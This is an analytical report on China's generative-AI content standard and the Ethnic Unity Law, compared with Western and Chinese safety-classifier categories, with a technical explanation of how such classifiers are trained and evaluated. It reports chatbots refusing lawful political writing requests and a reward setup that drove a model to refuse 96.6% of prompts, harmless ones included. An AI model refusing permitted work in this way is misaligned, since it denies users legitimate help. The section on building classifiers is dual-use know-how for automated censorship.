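The licensing process pushes providers to follow the standard. Under the interim measures, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that providers must assess themselves against the basic requirements when they file, and submit the reports to the regulator. According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing work.

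According to NetEase, a technology company cited by Bit Wise, provincial regulators often demand better scores than the draft required. NetEase recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and aiming for a refusal rate of at least 97%. But NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits when developers think the official minimum isn't enough.

Other evidence suggests weaker enforcement. Developers almost always run the required tests themselves, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing quoted by Bit Wise argued that companies could hide non-compliant training data from regulators. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, also doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry. This is compatible with the evidence of stronger enforcement, because a regulator can easily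 test a chatbot's answers but would struggle to inspect billions of training documents.

### The official justification and the objections

The stated purpose of the 2020 provisions is to create "a good cyber ecology", protect the rights of citizens and organisations, and maintain national security and public interests. The stated reasons for the interim measures are much the same, with the addition of the "healthy development" of generative AI. The 2025 standard's introduction refers to the many new cybersecurity risks created by the technology.

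For much of the list, this is an ordinary argument for consumer protection. A chatbot can harm people by revealing their personal information, defaming them or giving them dangerously wrong medical advice. The standard also requires services suitable for minors to let guardians limit how minors use them.

The argument is much weaker for "harming the national image", where the state is protecting its own reputation. The list has a separate risk for false and harmful information, so the national image category matters most for true statements and opinions. Its wording does not exempt accurate reporting.

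In its introduction to the May 2024 draft, CSET says the draft focuses mainly on content "the Communist Party finds objectionable", such as pornography, hate speech, defamation and criticism of the party's monopoly on power. CSET says the companion standard on training data, also from the State Administration for Market Regulation, treats censoring unflattering views of China as part of "safety".

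Critics have called the 2020 provisions too vague since they took effect. Business Insider reported at the time that China Law Translate, a project that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, called the conditions "distressingly vague and easily abused". Business Insider also warned that officials could use the rules to suppress news about the coronavirus, then spreading. A ban on "spreading rumors" is especially risky early in an epidemic, when even accurate reports may be impossible to confirm.

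Any content policy needs some open terms, because nobody can list every harmful text in advance, but people can only predict how an open term will apply if they can see how officials have applied it before. When a company submits its keyword list privately and a regulator asks for changes, other writers and developers learn nothing from the decision. Officials remain free to decide case by case, and a cautious company will tend to block anything that might cause trouble. The limit on refusals partly counteracts this in chatbots, but the 2020 provisions set no comparable limit on how many harmless posts a platform may delete.

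### The Ethnic Unity Law

The content that developers must detect can expand even if nobody amends the standard, because the list includes anything prohibited by other laws. A recent example is the *中华人民共和国民族团结进步促进法* (Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress), which the National People's Congress passed on 12 March 2026 and which took effect on 1 July. Wei's *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (2026) presents the final text alongside the two earlier drafts.

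Article 31 forbids anyone to produce or spread text, images, audio or video containing ethnic hatred, ethnic discrimination or other content that "undermines ethnic unity and progress". Network operators that find such content in their users' posts must immediately stop transmitting it, remove it, keep records and report it to the authorities. If an operator neglects this duty, officials can order it to correct the problem under Article 61, and can punish it if it refuses or the case is serious.

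Earlier rules already covered much of this. Ethnic hatred and discrimination are among the 31 risks, and the 2020 provisions ban content "inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination to undermine ethnic unity". Under that wording, a text breaks the rule only if it incites hatred or discrimination. The new law treats hatred and discrimination as examples of a wider class, so a text could contain neither and still count as undermining unity.

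Another invented post reads, "My daughter's school has stopped teaching in Tibetan, and nobody asked the parents." It expresses no hostility towards any group. But Article 15 makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids anyone to obstruct people from learning or using it. Under the same article, the state respects and protects the learning and use of minority languages, which the parent could cite in defence of the post. A developer updating a classifier has to decide how to label such posts, and the law gives no test for this.

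Before the law took effect, critics predicted that officials would interpret it broadly. In *China*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Dang (2026) reports their concern that the law gives the authorities more room to present demands for cultural autonomy as separatism, which is already one of the 31 risks. Amnesty International warns in *China* (2026) that the law could further criminalise promoting minority languages and documenting human rights abuses.

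Article 14 of the law also requires citizens to uphold the image of the Chinese nation, respect the history of its formation and development, and refrain from insulting or belittling it. The word for "nation" is *Zhonghua minzu*, which refers to all of China's ethnic groups as one people. A historian who argued that Tibet or Xinjiang was once independent could therefore be at risk, even without mentioning the present government.

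## How do these categories compare with those of safety classifiers elsewhere?

Most of the subjects in China's 2025 standard also appear on lists written for safety classifiers in other countries. Violence, sexual content and hatred are on all the main lists, and privacy and self-harm are on nearly all. The clearest difference is that the Chinese standard also names subversion, separatism and harm to the national image.

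### Five lists side by side

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, defines nine categories for a family of classifiers that anyone can download. Meta's equivalent, Llama Guard 4, was released in April 2025. It has 14 categories, according to NVIDIA's copy of Meta's documentation, *llama guard 4 12b*, and they are essentially the same ones that Llama Guard 3 used in 2024. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that tests AI systems, defined 12 "hazards" in *AILuminate* (2025) and still uses 12. OpenAI's 13 categories cover only six subjects because some subjects are split into several categories. For example, self-harm, the intention to self-harm and instructions for self-harm are counted separately.

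| Subject | 2025 standard (31) | Qwen3Guard (9) | Llama Guard 4 (14) | MLCommons (12) | OpenAI (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Promoting violence or terrorism | Violent | Violent Crimes | Violent Crimes | Violence; graphic violence |
| Sexual content | Pornography | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Three categories, one on children | Three categories, one on children | Two categories, one on minors |
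| Self-harm | Only as harm to a person's health | Suicide & Self-Harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | Suicide and Self-Harm | Three categories |
| Privacy | Invasion of privacy | Personally Identifiable Information | Privacy | Privacy | None |
| Hatred | Ethnic hatred; nine types of discrimination | Part of Unethical Acts | Hate | Hate | Hate; harassment |
| Copyright | Infringing copyright | Copyright Violation | Intellectual Property | Intellectual Property | None |
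| Help with non-violent crime | Only through the catch-all for other laws | Non-violent Illegal Acts | Non-Violent Crimes | Nonviolent Crimes | Illicit |
| False political information | False and harmful information | Politically Sensitive Topics | Elections | None | None |
| Subversion, separatism, national image | Named | None | None | None | None |

Two category lists can use the same word for different rules. Under the MLCommons definition, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. OpenAI's violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, so an accurate war report could fall into it.

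The categories of subversion and separatism also partly overlap with the other lists. A text urging readers to bomb a ministry would break a rule on all five lists. A text calling for multiparty elections, or for Tibetan independence by peaceful means, would normally fall under only the Chinese standard. These categories therefore mostly add a restriction on peaceful politics to an ordinary ban on inciting violence.

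MLCommons deliberately allows some harsh speech about politics. Its hate category permits a chatbot to demean people for their political affiliation. Its defamation category covers only statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, and falsehoods about anyone who died at least 25 years ago are acceptable. China's 2020 provisions, by contrast, prohibit insults to heroes and martyrs, many of whom died well over 25 years ago.

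The MLCommons list is stricter about voting. A chatbot breaks its "specialized advice" rule by telling a user when and where to vote without a disclaimer, even if the information is correct, because annotators check only whether the response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer. Meta has a separate Elections category for false information about how elections work.

Categories based on crime can also restrict political content indirectly. OpenAI defines "illicit" content as advice or instructions for committing illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as its example. Advice on holding a march without a permit would fit this definition wherever such marches are illegal. A developer who applied local law literally could block advice about protests without adding a political category.

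### The political category in Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category is much narrower than its name suggests. It covers deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The information must also be "demonstrably untrue" and risk deceiving the public or causing social harm. The invented post about the county hospital would fit only if its author knew that the marble floors didn't exist. The definition excludes true criticism of a leader, however damaging.

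Another Chinese company, Ant Group, which is behind the payment service Alipay, uses a broader definition. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's classifier for text and images. Its default political category covers "political advocacy, rumors, unrest, historical distortion, or attacks on political figures", and its subcategories include subversion. Content doesn't have to be false to fall into this category, so an ordinary campaign leaflet could qualify.

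Qwen3Guard may also apply its political category more broadly than the published definition suggests. *TWGuard* (2026) reports a test on Taiwanese text in which Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless examples, or about 4%. Eighteen of the 21 involved politics, and many were general discussions of public figures or related topics. The test used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which treats "controversial" texts as unsafe, and a more permissive setting might have passed some of them. But a general discussion of a politician doesn't match the published definition, so the classifier seems to have learned a broader category than its developers defined.

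The 2025 standard expects classifiers to cover all 31 risks, so a Chinese chatbot provider couldn't rely on Qwen3Guard's nine categories alone. *CHILLGuard* (2026) presents a classifier designed to close this gap, with five groups and 31 categories like the standard's. Its developers argue that mainstream category lists are "misaligned with China's regulatory framework" and ignore features of Chinese such as homophones and allusions.

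### Law, expected harm and agreement among experts

The CHILLGuard developers base their list on the 2020 provisions, the interim measures on generative AI and China's Civil Code. Legal requirements are a good justification for the categories in a compliance tool, because a company takes a real risk if it ignores one, but they can't show that the law is right to require those categories.

MLCommons relied on agreement among experts to choose its categories. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a working group developed an early version of the taxonomy over ten weeks. The group interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, along with research papers, policy papers and companies' community guidelines. For the 2025 version, anyone could join the working group, though most participants were researchers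 and engineers. The group chose the hazards by consensus and aimed to set a minimum standard for all regions. The AI Alliance, an industry group, says the taxonomy focuses on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions.

Lists made by consensus tend to leave out contested topics, such as elections. *AILuminate* has no separate elections hazard. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) excludes elections and disinformation from its own taxonomy because that part of the MLCommons standard remains "unstable". Meta based its list largely on the MLCommons taxonomy but added Elections.

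OpenAI and Alibaba mainly appeal to expected harm. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the moderation model is mainly meant to help developers protect their users and applications from possible harms. A provider that screens content for thousands of unrelated apps has little reason to decide which political opinions are acceptable. Alibaba says it aims to cover "widely recognized societal and ethical safety concerns", a phrase that does not specify who must recognise them.

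Developers borrow categories from one another, so the overlap between these lists is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks. Meta drew on MLCommons, which had reviewed earlier taxonomies. Another classifier, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), uses an existing taxonomy called S-Eval to avoid the biases that a new one could introduce. Borrowing makes results easier to compare, but it also passes on the biases of the original taxonomy.

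### One technique with different lists?

To an engineer, safety filtering and censorship can look like the same technique applied to different lists. Several recent classifiers support this view because the operator can replace the list without retraining the model. SingGuard, for example, takes a written policy along with the text and is instructed to judge the text only against the categories supplied. It should pass the hospital post if the policy prohibits threats of violence, but flag it if the policy prohibits embarrassing local officials.

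American developers offer this flexibility too. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that users can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as labeling content under whatever policy the user provides. A censor could download gpt-oss-safeguard and supply a list of forbidden political opinions, and a school could use a Chinese classifier to detect bullying.

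SingGuard isn't a completely neutral tool, though. The Ant Group team warns that classifiers can learn fixed associations between certain content and certain labels, so the model may still partly follow the old list of categories after an operator replaces it. In tests where the rules changed, SingGuard averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model from Alibaba.

A defender of safety filtering can reply that what matters is who sets the list, whether it is public, and whether somebody can appeal against a decision, not the technique. The bodies that set the lists do have different powers. MLCommons can give a chatbot a poor grade, but unlike China's internet regulator, it can't shut down the company that made it.

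The two sides differ less clearly in how much they make public. China publishes the names of its 31 risks, but not the detailed criteria. Secrecy is also common in child protection, where hardly anyone disputes the need for a category. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI broke with this practice in November 2026, when it published evaluation details for a new image classifier announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

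Whether users can appeal depends mostly on the platform. OpenAI suggests that developers can send flagged content to human reviewers, but each developer decides whether users can contest the result.

Even a public list with a right of appeal can be unjust. Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the king a crime, is published, and defendants can appeal to higher courts. It would do well on two of the three questions in the defender's reply, yet people go to prison under it for criticising a head of state. A fair comparison also has to look at what each category forbids.

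### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of expression and allows governments to restrict it only under three conditions:

- Legality: a law must state the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
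- Necessity and proportionality: the restriction must be needed for that aim and go no further than the aim requires.

The treaty binds governments that have ratified it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so for China the test is more a moral standard than an enforceable one. The treaty also does not directly bind companies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) relies on separate UN principles, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. The Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. It is independent of Meta, although Meta funds it through a trust. A useful question about a category written by a company is whether a government could justifiably make it compulsory.

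The 2025 standard's category of harming the national image does badly on legality, because the standard lists the risk without defining it and a writer can't tell in advance which criticism is too much. Its aim is also doubtful. Article 19 protects the reputations of "others", which is hard to apply to a state's image, and the Oversight Board notes that the UN Human Rights Committee considers laws penalising criticism of a government incompatible with the covenant. China could argue that the aim is national security, since the standard lists national security and national image under the same risk. But the category would still fail on necessity, because it also covers true statements that threaten nobody. A rule against disclosing military secrets would protect security while restricting much less speech.

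Qwen3Guard's definition of Politically Sensitive Topics comes much closer to meeting the legality condition, since it requires a deliberate and demonstrable falsehood, although "social harm" is vague. Preventing people from missing an election because of a false polling date would be a legitimate aim. Automatic blocking is harder to defend as necessary, because a classifier usually can't tell from a text alone whether the author was lying or mistaken, and a correction may be enough to prevent the harm. A government might be able to justify a narrow rule on voting information with human review, but it would struggle to justify automatically removing every disputed claim about history.

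OpenAI defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". The definition is circular, and "any target" could include a president or a ministry, so a criminal law with this wording should fail the legality test. Protecting people from threats and abuse is still a legitimate aim. Proportionality depends on what happens to flagged text. A children's game might reasonably hide a borderline insult, but deleting the same insult from a whole country's social media would need a much stronger reason, especially if the target was a politician.

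Vague wording also appears outside Chinese lists. Developers can ignore OpenAI's harassment category, so it does less damage than a compulsory one would. Its aim is also easier to defend than protecting a state's image.

### Political restriction without a political category

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study is evidence that chatbots can restrict political speech even when the published safety lists contain no rule against criticising governments. In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

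For each place, they asked about four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. They requested a critical protest flyer and a satirical poem in two prompts, yes-or-no opinions in three, and material involving violence in two. The researchers sent every prompt five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia. They collected 13,524 of a possible 14,000 responses and used classifiers to identify refusals, counting evasive answers as refusals. The classifiers' labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate test sample.

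The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
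| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The researchers had switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models' own training. None of the 14 category names in Meta's Llama Guard 4 refers to criticising a head of state, yet Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. But Llama Guard is a separate model, and Meta may have trained Llama 4 under different rules. A company's published list of categories is therefore an incomplete guide to what its chatbot will refuse.

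The study can't show that restrictive laws caused the refusals. It covered only ten places, which the researchers chose deliberately. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of free speech, which suggests that the models react to some politically sensitive subjects regardless of local law. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president but refused all five against Cambodia's king. The gap also disappeared for the other types of request, as the models refused 41% of opinion questions and more than 90% of requests involving violence for both groups of places.

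Some refusals cited the relevant country's law. When the researchers requested a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws." The Board warns that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it refused. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it didn't write protest flyers about any political leader, but it wrote all five requested against King Charles III.

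Caution about the user's safety may explain part of the pattern. When models said that people should not protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their rationales mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive governments. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on supporting a restrictive government, it advised against doing so, usually citing human rights. But it sometimes said there were no good reasons to protest against the same governments. That looks more like caution than political loyalty, although it would be little help to someone planning a lawful protest.

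## How is a classifier trained on labelled instructions?

To train a classifier, a developer gives a language model thousands of texts, each with written instructions and the correct answer, and adjusts the model until it assigns those answers a high probability. The developer then sets the threshold for flagging a text. Nobody has documented a state censor's classifier in this much detail, so the best evidence on the method comes from published safety classifiers, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

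### Preparing the examples

The category definitions come first, because annotators need them to choose labels. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes Meta's first classifier of this kind, separates the list of categories from the guidelines on what counts as a violation within each one. A category such as "criticism of local government" needs these guidelines because it could cover any complaint about a public hospital, or only complaints that name an official.

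Next, developers collect texts. A random sample of posts would contain very few examples of the rarer categories, so developers generate more. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team gave language models a few examples from each category, plus keywords such as "TNT", and had them write more. The team also generated pairs of similar sentences with different labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger.

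A censor could do the same with the invented post about the county hospital and the marble floors. The harmless version might be "The new government offices have marble floors and open on Monday." Because both posts mention the marble, the classifier has to learn to detect the complaint.

Somebody then has to label the texts. Meta's in-house experts labelled all 13,997 examples for Llama Guard, while Alibaba had several large Qwen models vote on the examples that had no label. Finally, the developer turns each example into a labelled instruction, which might look like this:

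- Instruction: "Decide whether the post belongs to a category below. Answer 'flag' or 'allow'. After 'flag', give the category number. 1: criticism of local government. 2: advertising."
- Text: "Third night with no bed at the county hospital, but the new government offices have marble floors."
- Answer: "flag 1"

Llama Guard's instructions also specify whether to judge the user's message or the chatbot's reply. A reply can be harmless by itself but harmful as an answer to a particular question.

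### What the training rewards

A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task, adjusts the model's weights to make the labelled answers more probable. The quantity it reduces is called the loss. For one example, with x standing for the instruction and the text, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the loss is:

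loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer, given the instruction and the text. Suppose the model gives "flag" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "1" a probability of 0.90. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.62. If further training raises the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.98, the loss falls to 0.07. A model that gave "flag" a probability of only 0.01 would have a loss of 4.6 from that token alone, so the loss heavily penalizes confident disagreement with the label.

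The loss measures only how closely the classifier's output matches the label. In its basic form, it weights both kinds of error equally, so wrongly flagging a joke raises the loss as much as missing a call for violence if the classifier gave the correct label the same probability in both cases. Developers can change this by weighting some parts of the loss more heavily. Ant Group's *SingGuard*, for example, uses separate weights for the verdict, the written reasoning and the category.

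Annotators often disagree about similar posts. If they flag 70 out of every 100 posts that the model can't tell apart, the average loss from the verdict is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "flag". This loss is lowest when p is 0.70, so a well-trained model's probability is an estimate of how often annotators would flag such a post.

The estimate also depends on the mix of training examples. When Alibaba's team doubled the share of safe examples, Qwen3Guard classified some borderline texts as safe that it had previously classified as unsafe. A developer can therefore change a classifier's decisions without changing any definitions or labels.

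### Reading a score from the probabilities

The word "flag" tells the operator nothing about how close the decision was, but the model's probabilities do. Suppose it gives "flag" 0.54 and "allow" 0.21, with the remaining 0.25 spread over tokens that aren't valid answers. The score is the probability of "flag" divided by the total for the two valid answers:

score = p(flag) ÷ [p(flag) + p(allow)] = 0.54 ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

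SingGuard uses this formula to measure its confidence in its first verdict. Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard's score directly from the probability of the first token. To score each category separately, they ran the model once per category, with only that category in the instruction.

The operator needs access to the model's probabilities to do any of this. A stored answer that contains only a category name can't be turned into a score later.

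### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a post belongs to the forbidden category. If the platform flags the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong flag. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

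p > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If a wrong flag and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A platform that uses a threshold of 70% treats a wrong flag as about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%.

If 10,000 posts each have a 2% chance of being forbidden, about 200 of them are forbidden and 9,800 are harmless. If the platform loses 1 yuan for each harmless post it deletes and 99 yuan for each forbidden post it misses, leaving all the posts up costs it about 19,800 yuan. Deleting them all costs about 9,800 yuan, so the platform saves about 10,000 yuan by deleting everything, including the 9,800 harmless posts.

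The platform's calculation leaves out the cost to the people who wrote the posts. If each wrong deletion also costs the writer 5 yuan, the threshold that minimises the total cost is 6 ÷ (6 + 99), or about 5.7%. The platform will still use 1%, so it will delete posts with a 1% to 5.7% chance of being forbidden, which the higher threshold would keep. A company that is punished only for missing forbidden posts, and loses nothing by deleting harmless ones, has a threshold of zero, so its best policy is to delete any post that has any chance of being forbidden. In practice, deletions annoy users and the company has to pay reviewers, which keeps the threshold above zero, but each of these costs can be much smaller than the harm to the writers.

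The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a similar effect in a chatbot. Alibaba's team used Qwen3Guard to score the replies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, during training. One version received a reward of 1 for a safe reply and 0 for anything else, with no penalty for refusing. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts. The team trained another version with a penalty for refusals and a reward for helpfulness. It refused 5.3% of the time, but a separate model judged only 86.5% of its replies safe, compared with 99.7% for the first version.

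The threshold formula only works if a score of 0.02 really means 2 chances in 100. Developers often train on far more forbidden texts than they will meet in use, which makes the scores too high. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

real odds = odds from the score × (real base odds ÷ training base odds)

Suppose half the training examples were forbidden, but only one post in 1,000 is forbidden on the platform. A post that scores 0.90 has uncorrected odds of 9 to 1 of being forbidden. The corrected odds are 9 × (1 ÷ 999), which is a probability of about 0.9%. This is below even the 1% threshold, so the platform should leave the post alone. The correction assumes that forbidden and harmless posts otherwise resemble the ones in the training data. A safer method is to label a sample of recent posts and count how many with each score are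 forbidden.

### Testing on examples held back

A model can memorise its training examples, so developers hold some labelled examples back for testing. Inan and colleagues trained on three quarters of their examples and kept the rest for evaluation. Developers who tune a threshold need a third set, because choosing the threshold that does best on the test set makes the classifier look better than it is.

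Llama Guard did much better on Meta's own test set than elsewhere. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's set of user prompts, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's tool was slightly ahead, with 0.856 to 0.847. Each classifier did best on its own company's labels, so a high score on a developer's own test is weak evidence of how the classifier would do under somebody else's rules.

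Small categories make the results less reliable. Meta had only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, so a quarter of them would be about 22. A few unusual prompts could considerably change that category's score.

For Qwen3Guard, Alibaba reports F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 90.0 out of 100 on seven English sets of user prompts when Alibaba used the better of its strict and loose settings for each set. The competitors didn't get the same choice, and the best of them, PolyGuard, averaged 87.0. With one setting throughout, Qwen3Guard would have averaged about 86. Alibaba could reasonably argue that each test set follows a different policy, and that operators would choose the setting that suited their own. Qwen3Guard's advantage is more convincing for chatbot replies, where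 the strict setting alone averaged 83.6 and the best competitor averaged 79.9.

The most relevant result for censorship comes from Alibaba's in-house set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts. Qwen3Guard's strict setting scored 88.6, against 48.3 for PolyGuard and 19.8 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard scored low mostly because Meta trained it for different categories. High scores on this set are fairly easy to get, because 862 of its 1,412 prompts are labelled harmful. A program that flagged every prompt would score about 76, higher than the 72.3 from Qwen3Guard's loose setting.

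### Three levels instead of two

Qwen3Guard has two settings because it gives one of three verdicts, "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The strict setting treats controversial texts as unsafe, and the loose setting treats them as safe.

Alibaba had few examples that people had labelled controversial, so its team used models to label more. The team split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on one half, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples so that one classifier was stricter than the other. Both classifiers then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text "controversial" if the two labels conflicted. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

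A "controversial" label therefore usually means that two versions of a classifier gave a text different labels. This is useful for finding borderline texts, but it doesn't show that people disagree about them. If both versions had learned to flag every discussion of a politician, those discussions would count as unsafe rather than controversial.

The choice of setting greatly affects the score. On OpenAI's dataset, which follows a more permissive policy, the largest model scored 81.3 with the loose setting and 68.8 with the strict one. On Aegis, which has stricter rules, the scores were 76.0 with the loose setting and 91.4 with the strict one.

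### Checking an answer during generation

Chatbots usually display their answers as they write them, so Alibaba built a second version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks each token as the chatbot generates it. It uses small additional layers to turn its internal state into a probability for each label, instead of writing out a verdict. The loss is again the negative log probability of the correct label, averaged over all the tokens in the reply.

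This requires a label for every token, which would be tedious for human annotators, so Alibaba's team automated the work. Several language models continued each harmful reply from every point in it, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard judged the continuations. If at least 85% of the continuations from a point were unsafe or controversial, a larger model checked whether the text up to that point was already unsafe. The team labelled the reply as harmful from the first token that met both conditions. The larger model's check matters because a harmless opening can easily lead to harmful continuations.

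In use, the classifier flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms. In a test on 813 replies, it flagged the same sentence as human annotators about 86% of the time. Its average F1 was around two points lower than that of the version that reads whole replies. This kind of classifier could make chatbot censorship harder to notice, because stopping a reply within a sentence is much less conspicuous than deleting it after the user has read it.

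### Four ways to build a classifier

Developers can build a classifier without fine-tuning a model on their own labels. The alternatives differ most in how much work it takes to change the rules, which matters to a censor whose forbidden subjects can change within days.

| Design | Example | What a new category requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt a general model | GPT-5.1 with written instructions | Editing the instructions |
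| Fine-tune a language model | Llama Guard | New examples, corrected old labels and retraining |
| Train a small model on a large model's labels | The smaller Qwen3Guard models | Relabelling by the large model and retraining |
| Train a model to apply whatever policy it receives | gpt-oss-safeguard, SingGuard | Editing the policy |

All four also need fresh tests after a change, and those tests need some reliable labels.

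Prompting a general model is the quickest way to start, and the leaked Chinese prompt appears to be an example. In 2023, when Inan and colleagues gave Llama 2 the task without training it further, it didn't produce answers in the right format. General models are now much better. In Ant Group's tests on nine sets of user prompts, GPT-5.1 averaged an F1 of 86.0, compared with 87.4 for the specially trained SingGuard. SingGuard had also trained on other examples from some of the same datasets, which probably helped it. The main drawback of a large general model is the cost of running it on every post.

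Fine-tuning produces a smaller and cheaper classifier, but makes the rules harder to change. If officials forbid complaints about wasteful public buildings, the developer has to find or write examples of such complaints, and also search the old training data for posts that are now wrongly marked "allow", possibly including the hospital post. Any old labels left in place will train the model to allow posts that the new rule forbids. The work gets easier after the first time. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, to match Llama 2 trained on all of it.

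Editing the definitions in the instruction is often not enough to change how a fine-tuned model classifies content. If every training example contained the same definitions, they never helped predict which answer was correct, so the model could reduce its loss without using them. It may then keep applying the old rules after the definitions change.

When a large model supplies the labels, the developer can rewrite that model's instructions, run it again over the stored texts and retrain the small model on the new labels. This replaces most of the human work with computing, but the small model also learns the large one's mistakes. A smaller model can be only slightly less accurate than a larger one. Qwen3Guard's smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), averaged 88.1 on the English prompts, while the version with 8 billion averaged 90.0. Both averages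 use the better setting for each dataset.

Developers can also train the small model on the large model's probabilities, which, unlike plain labels, show which cases were close. Ant Group used this kind of distillation to improve a SingGuard model with 2 billion parameters. The small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token closer to those of the 8-billion-parameter version. This closed about 70% of the gap between the two models' average scores.

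### Classifiers that read the policy

The fourth design makes the policy part of the input and trains the model to depend on it. Meta used a basic form of this for Llama Guard, sometimes removing the violated category from an example's instruction and changing the correct answer to "safe". Because the same text could then have either answer, the model could reduce its loss only by using the category list. SingGuard extended this by adding exceptions to rules, widening or narrowing the rules, and relabelling the same texts after each change.

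According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company instead used reinforcement learning to train the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, rewarding the model when its verdict matched the correct judgement of human experts. The model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and developers can read this reasoning to find unclear passages in their policy. However, OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. Giving it to a blocked user as the official explanation would therefore be risky.

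In OpenAI's main test, each model received several policies at once and had to give the right verdict on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did this for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. Scores on this test can be low even when a model is usually right on each policy. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only about 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. On OpenAI's older moderation dataset, gpt-oss-safeguard scored an F1 of 82.9 and the general model 80.4, so the special training helped less when the task was simpler.

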